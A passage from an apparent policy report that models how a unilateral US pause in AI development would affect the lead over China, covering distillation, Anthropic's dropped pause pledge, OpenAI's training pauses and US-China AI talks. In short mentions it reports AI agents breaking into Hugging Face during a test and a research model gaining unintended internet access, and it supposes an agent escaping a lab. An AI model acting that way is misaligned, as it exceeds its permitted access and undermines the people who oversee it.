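| Trains and releases as usual | Leader 3 months ahead | Leader 3 months ahead |
| Stops training | Follower 0.6 months ahead | Follower 2.7 months ahead |
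| Trains but releases nothing | Leader 5.4 months ahead | Leader 3.3 months ahead |

The follower cannot overtake the leader during a pause of three months or less, whatever the value of f. If the leader instead slows to half speed for six months, the two sides end up level. Long pauses are much riskier. After a two-year pause, the follower would be 4.2 months ahead if f is 0.2 and almost 19 months ahead if f is 0.9.

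How quickly the leader could recover also depends on f. If the leader resumed normal speed after six months while the follower continued at f, the leader would catch up in about three weeks with f at 0.2, but in 27 months with f at 0.9.

#### How large is f?

Nobody has measured f, but the distillation experiments and the opinions of people who train models suggest that Chinese developers would be only modestly worse off without access to Claude. During a pause, they could still distill from existing Claude models and would miss only the new ones.

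The growth of compute also helps estimate f. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight months, and developers double their compute every six, compute accounts for four-sevenths of progress. A Chinese company whose compute grew that fast would have an f of 0.57 even if it discovered no new methods, and it would be 1.7 months ahead after a six-month American pause. With no new methods, f would be as low as 0.2 only if the company's compute doubled about every 17 months. Chinese companies do invent methods, so f is probably well above 0.2 unless export controls greatly slow the growth of their compute.

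#### Two claims that pull against each other

Many people in Washington believe both that Chinese progress comes mainly from copying and that China would surge ahead if the United States paused. These beliefs conflict, because the first implies a low f and the second a high one. If the American agencies are right that distillation is the core of Chinese companies' strategy, a six-month pause risks very little.

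If f is low, racing with open access should also gain little, because each new American release helps the follower improve too. The leader's models get better, but its lead stays at three months. Keeping new models private would extend the lead much more. If f is high, keeping models private adds almost nothing to the lead and a pause gives up much of it, but then copying can't be the main reason that China is close.

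The two beliefs are compatible if the pause is very long, or if even a few weeks of Chinese leadership would be a disaster. People who hold both beliefs should say which condition they have in mind.

### What the calculation leaves out

The "leader" in this calculation is the whole American industry. A company considering a pause on its own has more to fear from its American rivals than from China. If only Anthropic paused, OpenAI and Google would keep releasing models, and Chinese developers would keep learning from them. The American lead over China would stay about the same, but Anthropic would fall six months behind its American rivals.

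If American companies paused training but kept building data centres, they could progress faster than before when they resumed because they would have more compute. But if investors stopped paying for chips during the pause, they would come back weaker.

Unreleased models would also help the leader. If it has one that is two months better than its public model, its real lead is five months rather than three. After a six-month pause in which it releases nothing, it would still be ahead by 1.4 months if f is 0.2, and behind by only 0.7 months if f is 0.9.

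Theft would mainly hurt a leader that trains in secret, because a leader that has stopped training has less for a follower to steal. If a follower stole the newest private model at the end of the six months, it would immediately eliminate a lead of 5.4 months.

AI that does AI research could outweigh every other factor. Epoch AI calls it a wildcard that might widen the gap in the next few years even if the compute gap stays the same. If private models doubled the leader's speed, six months of secret training would produce a lead of 12 − 3f months, between 9.3 and 11.4. But if the leader paused and the follower doubled its own speed after catching up, a follower with an f of 0.9 would finish 5.4 months ahead instead of 2.7. Pausing shortly before AI can automate research is therefore riskier than pausing well before, although the danger of losing control is also greatest then.

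Finally, China might respond to the pause. It could see an opportunity and invest heavily in AI, or take the pause as a sign that the danger is real and slow down too. So f depends on political decisions as well as technology.

### Saving up a lead for safety work

The best-known argument for racing is that a lead gives the leader more time. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader can use part of it to make its AI safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this passage to criticise it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants democracies to negotiate from strength, and has called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

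*Racing to the Precipice* supports Aschenbrenner on one point, that a leader with a bigger lead can take more safety precautions. But a leader that is three months ahead can stop for only three months before the follower catches up, and racing with open access doesn't extend that lead.

Secret training could give the leader more time. Suppose the leader trained privately for six months and then stopped, still releasing nothing. In the calculation above, the follower would need another 27 months to catch up if f is 0.2, but less than four months if f is 0.9. So Aschenbrenner's plan works best if Chinese developers depend heavily on copying and American companies stop giving them anything to copy. It also requires good protection against theft, which he argued for.

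The harder problem is getting anyone to use the lead to slow down. Rendall and colleagues object that the Trump administration has announced it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be safe. A company that has just moved ahead also has investors to satisfy and American rivals close behind. Anyone who defends racing as a way to gain time for safety should say in advance how large a lead is enough and who would then order the pause.

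Aschenbrenner's plan also assumes that China would watch the United States approach superintelligence without attacking, and would then accept American terms. Rendall and colleagues doubt both assumptions. They add that a government with a monopoly on superintelligence could become a dictatorship at home.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that rivals would sabotage any state close to dominance through AI, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on its data centres. They expect this threat to deter every state from trying. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

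The United States would lose less by pausing if it could sabotage a Chinese project that was about to pull far ahead. But if China could do the same to a US project, the United States couldn't win by racing.

The threat may not be believable, though. Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether cyberattacks could stop a large AI programme, and find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over computing that looks harmless. They think a government might take that risk if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself, but by then the government might have little time left to act.

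The possibility of sabotage also makes secret training more dangerous. Keeping new models private protects the lead best in the calculation above, but Beijing could see it as a rush to build superintelligence. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns of this kind of misreading, where one country's reasonable hedging looks like aggression to another. An American company that hid its best models to stop distillation could give China a reason to attack its data centres.

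### Does racing defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the racers' assumptions and argue that they lead to the opposite conclusion. People who want to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman draw three consequences:

- A rival that expects such an advantage has good reason to attack before the project is finished.
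- An AI that can defeat the world's armies would be a mortal threat to its owner if it escaped control. It would also have to improve extremely fast to leave every rival behind, which leaves little time to make it safe.
- The few people in charge of it would gain the same power over their own country.

They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 2.

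This is a good reply to the claim that no agreement could ever hold. It is a weaker argument for pausing unilaterally, as one of their own examples shows. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China builds it, with equally bad results, if the United States holds back. A government that cares only about national survival will then build it.

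Whether the United States can safely slow down alone depends on how much a pause would help China. If China had a 5% chance of building superintelligence during an American pause, pausing would be the safer choice. A low chance therefore strengthens the case for pausing unilaterally, even for a government that considers only its own interests.

Their first assumption is also in tension with the evidence on copying. If each advance reaches Chinese developers within months, as it has so far, ordinary progress gives nobody a lasting military advantage. The winner would need a jump so fast that a three-month lead was decisive. Someone who doesn't expect such a jump has less reason to race or to fear losing.

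The United States has choices besides racing and pausing. *The IAEA Solution* models a deal in which the leader shares technical discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue a dangerous kind of technology. American companies could offer China legal access to models on these terms, but the offer is worth little while Chinese developers can get the same answers through resellers. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare for disasters and hostile uses of AI instead of trying to win or slow the race. Such preparation is worth doing whatever the value of f.

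### Is China's government racing to AGI?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks the race is partly an American invention. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper he co-wrote, describes technology companies promoting the story in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen used the same story in an essay against AI safety regulation.

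These companies benefit if politicians believe in a race, since that belief is a reason to regulate them less. The claim that there is a race could still be true, and that depends on what China is doing.

Some of the evidence supports Ó hÉigeartaigh. Rendall and colleagues write that China isn't obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. Abraham and colleagues cite signs that it may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models. According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Xi Jinping has spoken about the risk of losing control of AI. The Chinese government also still lets companies publish the weights of some of the country's best models, which would be odd if it expected the first country to build AGI to rule the world.

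Epoch AI, however, sees signs in China's latest Five-Year Plan that the government is moving towards a bigger push for AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan for reaching superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. That shows what one company wants, but Chinese companies can race without government orders, as American companies do. The Chinese government could also have a secret project that officials wouldn't reveal in public speeches.

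American leaders have talked about racing more openly. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. President Trump has written that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But his administration allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the United States isn't consistently racing either.

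China's government wants strong AI companies and its own chips, but there is little public evidence that it is racing to build AGI. It could start racing if it comes to believe that the United States is. In the stag hunt above, each country paused only if it was at least 44% confident that the other would too, and talk of winning at all costs lowers that confidence.

China's response to a pause by American companies matters more than what it wants today. Beijing could raise f by pooling the chips of Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies in one national project. Katzke and Futerman expect that an attempt at superintelligence would need the very largest data centres, which other countries could recognise. If so, the United States could pause, then restart if such a project appeared. With an f of 0.9, each month the United States took to notice the project after China had caught up would put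 China almost another month ahead.

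## How laboratories and governments have handled restraint

No country has tried a national pause in AI development. In 2026, however, American companies kept some models from the public, OpenAI twice stopped part of its training, and the American and Chinese governments began formal talks on AI risks.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's voluntary safety rules used to include a promise to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to stop developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the models reached the next level of danger. The promise didn't depend on what competitors did. Anthropic dropped it on 24 February 2026.

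Anthropic blamed a collective action problem in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). If one developer paused while others carried on, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the cautious developer could no longer do useful safety research. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the requirements were impossible for any company to meet alone.

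The post doesn't mention China or distillation, although Anthropic had publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax only the day before.

In the February policy, Anthropic still promised to delay development if it had both a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one and "clear evidence" that no competitor would soon have such a model. The delay would last until the company could argue convincingly that the risk of catastrophe was contained, or until it lost its lead.

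This resembles Roussel and colleagues' finding that a clear leader should pause even if its rival doesn't. But Anthropic is unlikely to meet the condition while OpenAI and Google are close and Chinese developers are three to seven months behind. If "soon" means within half a year, the promise may never apply.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many close observers think the change broke Anthropic's commitments, and that some now consider such promises by any laboratory worthless. Anthropic is right that it would lose its position among American companies if it paused alone, but it already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. The change had no visible effect on the gap with China, because no pause was under way.

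### Mythos and Astra

Two months later, Anthropic did keep a model, Mythos Preview, from the public because it could quickly find and exploit serious security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Selected organisations got access through Project Glasswing, which started in April so that defenders could find and fix flaws first. Anthropic later expanded the project to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, Defense One (2026) reports.

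A representative of a Chinese think tank also pressed Anthropic for access to Mythos at a closed meeting in Singapore, and Anthropic refused. Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which summarises a New York Times report, adds that the request alarmed White House security officials and that American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved it.

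The successor, Mythos 5, gives some idea of how much time defenders gain from a restricted release. Anthropic released it to approved users in June. On 4 November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Mythos 5 in British cyber tests. Defenders therefore had about five months before anyone could download a model that performed similarly on those tests.

The restriction doesn't seem to have widened the gap. But it is a poor test of whether keeping models private would do so, because Chinese developers could still learn from Anthropic's public models for most of that time, and from those of other American companies.

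OpenAI made a similar choice in September. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but to limit the strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first. Both companies were preparing to go public and wanted to reassure governments without worrying investors. A restricted release serves both aims, so it is weak evidence that a company would accept more expensive restraint.

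### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's first pause followed two warnings in the summer. Its AI agents had broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a security test, and early evidence suggested that Astra might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company described what it had stopped:

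- It paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
- It put its largest planned RL run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones.
- It suspended many other research jobs until they met new security rules.

OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new system for monitoring models during training and testing also adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention China. Anthropic responded that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

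The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI wrote in November that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

#### Looking for the pauses in the lag data

The measured lag shrank after the pauses. In Raschka's figures, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in July, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. The 31-day drop alone doesn't show that OpenAI's caution helped China catch up.

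The data don't support this. Raschka measured K3.1 Pro's lag from Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and Anthropic hadn't paused. OpenAI's August pause could have shortened the lag only if it delayed a model that would otherwise have reached Kimi's score before Fable 5.1 did. Astra is the obvious candidate, but OpenAI still hadn't released it on 1 September, so if the pause delayed it by two weeks, it would otherwise have come out after 18 August. The lag would then have been at most 78 days instead of 64, still shorter than K3's.

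Normal variation is also much larger than any effect of this size. Between its release and 3 December, K3.1 Pro's lag grew by 29 days, more than the two pauses combined, just because time passed.

The effect would be just as hard to see in test scores. The table shows how much progress a complete stop would prevent at the frontier's usual pace of about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index.

| Stop | Length | Progress missed |
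|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | 14 days | 0.5 points |
| OpenAI, September | 11 days | 0.4 points |
| All leading American companies, hypothetical | 3 months | 3.5 points |
| All leading American companies, hypothetical | 6 months | 7 points |

Epoch AI's range for a single model, GPT-5.2, is eight points wide, so even a three-month stop by the whole industry might be hard to detect from one or two models. OpenAI's pauses were only partial, and its researchers could use the time to plan. The pauses show that a leading company can stop training for safety reasons and start again, but they don't show how China would respond to a long stop.

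### Calls to slow down, and a lawsuit

Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes for an industry-wide slowdown. Pachocki wrote in September that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes" (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI has promised to advocate for compatible international rules on when development "should slow or stop".

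According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok) on 18 September. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

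Public support for a slowdown falls short of an agreement to carry one out, and Anthropic had declined to slow down only a month earlier. But the suit makes coordination riskier, because companies that agree to stop together may have to defend the agreement in court. A company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals. A law requiring all of them to stop would avoid both problems.

### The cryptography findings

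In December, reports emerged that the Trump administration had asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to pause work on mathematics that could help break encryption. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on this work. They hadn't broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. It is unclear whether all of them paused. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the results.

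The NSA disputes that it made such a request, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. The companies haven't announced a pause. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) wrote that, while testing unreleased models, both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their best models. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newest encryption standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

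The companies clearly restrained publication. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. In July, by contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described two attacks that Claude had helped find, neither of which affected any system in use.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or "a handful of AI laboratories". She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the joint statement supports her on this point. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found the weaknesses they disclosed, so a third laboratory with a similar model might find them too.

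A stolen proof would also be more useful than most stolen know-how, because it might fit on a few pages and need no further training runs. Even without theft, other researchers learn from the announcement that there is something to find. Secrecy may therefore delay them by only a few months. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the newer encryption in the first half of 2027. If Chinese developers take three to seven months to reach the same mathematical ability, they could get there before the move is complete. Turning a weakness into a working attack may take much more compute than finding it, which would give defenders more time.

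### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI risks, but they have not agreed to slow down. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they agreed on a new round of AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May. Former American officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington useful insight into China's advances and weaknesses.

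China and the United States held the first session of their AI dialogue in September, as part of trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. China's State Council confirmed both in nearly identical words, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

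In November, before Trump and Xi's third meeting of the year, in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to the same report. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

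A warning channel could still prevent a crisis, for example if an AI agent escaped from a laboratory in one country and attacked computers in the other. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

#### Proposals for wider agreements

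China has also proposed global arrangements for governing AI. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably based in Shanghai. Both proposals combine concern about risk with wider access to AI for developing countries, and the 2023 initiative opposes technological monopolies and barriers to the supply of AI technology. Rules against such barriers would help China against American export controls. China's concern about risk may still be sincere, but it doesn't ask leading developers to stop in either proposal.

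Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on 30 November for countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. China and the United States both belong to the G20, so the compact could include the two countries that matter most. As Burnham has described it, the compact wouldn't limit the pace of development, though independent checks could later help to enforce a limit.

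### What verification would need

A warning channel needs little verification because each side mainly reports on itself. Testing released models is harder for China. American and British officials can download Kimi and test it without asking Moonshot, but Chinese officials can't download Claude, and Anthropic doesn't offer it commercially in China. An agreement on testing would probably require some official access to closed American models, which is close to what Anthropic refused in Singapore.

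A limit on training would be much harder to check. Inspectors would need to know where the chips are, how heavily they are being used and whether they are training a model or serving users. Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a record of a model's weights, developers would keep a log of the training, and inspectors would check that the two matched.

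Undeclared smuggled chips could defeat such a system. Ten thousand chips could pretrain a model like K3 in about five weeks. At 1.5 kilowatts each, they would draw about 15 megawatts, or 1% of the restricted capacity that Nanos and colleagues believe is already in China. A limit on very large training runs would be easier to enforce, but it would miss models of K3's size. It would also miss distillation, which needs a tiny fraction of the compute.

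American companies would have to admit inspectors too, because Beijing would want proof that they weren't training models in secret. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all its critical development work, which could help inspectors. The logs would also contain the methods that a Chinese competitor would most like to steal, so inspectors would need a way to confirm how much training a company had done without learning its methods.

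### What Chinese laboratories have promised

Some Chinese companies have made safety commitments that look strong. Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. Signatories agreed to set thresholds for severe risk and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below them. Anthropic made a similar promise but dropped it in 2026. Signatories were also supposed to publish their safety policies by February 2025, but none of the 12 companies whose policies METR compares is Chinese.

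In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed domestic commitments. These cover safety teams, testing for dangerous behaviour, data security and openness about a model's limits, but set no level of danger at which a company must stop. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory went further in July 2025 by publishing a framework with "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" as early warnings. The laboratory isn't one of the six companies accused of distillation.

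Moonshot's release of K3.1 Pro shows current practice better than these documents do. Moonshot published the weights of a model with cyber capabilities similar to those Anthropic had reserved for approved users.

This imbalance weakens the case for restricted releases but doesn't eliminate it. Anthropic can delay the spread of a dangerous skill but can't prevent it if Chinese companies publish similar models a few months later. An agreement on which skills make a model too dangerous to publish might therefore improve safety more than a short American pause. It would also be easier to check, because anyone can see when a company publishes weights.

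### How accusations of copying enter the debate

People can use the accusations to argue against restraint in two ways. If Chinese companies keep the gap short by taking American work, a pause seems to give them time to use what they have taken. And if they break American companies' rules, they might break a pause agreement too.

The first argument is self-defeating, because the more China depends on copying, the less it gains from a pause. The second is a good reason to insist on verification but a weaker one to reject an agreement altogether, because governments would sign the agreement and there is little public evidence that Beijing directed the distillation.

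The accusations more directly support closer control of releases, since distillers can't query a private model. In July, after K3 came out, Washington was debating how tightly to control access to the best American models, according to Chow. Anthropic's view of the danger has changed. In October 2024 it removed protection against distillation from the security requirements for its less capable models, reasoning that they weren't dangerous enough to need it. By February 2026 it was citing distillation to argue for tighter chip controls.

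Beijing, by contrast, presents American restrictions as an attack on its development. The dispute makes each side's promises harder for the other to believe. On 8 September, Washington accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale copying, but it still agreed to a regular AI dialogue with Beijing later that month. The accusations would matter more in negotiations over a pause, where each side would have to trust the other not to erode its lead.

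Fear of theft can be a reason to stop research. Closing an API prevents distillation, but the surest way to keep a spy from copying a result is not to produce it. American officials reportedly had this worry about the cryptography work and saw China as a reason to slow it down. As Goldwasser objects, the argument fails if Chinese researchers would soon find the same result themselves.
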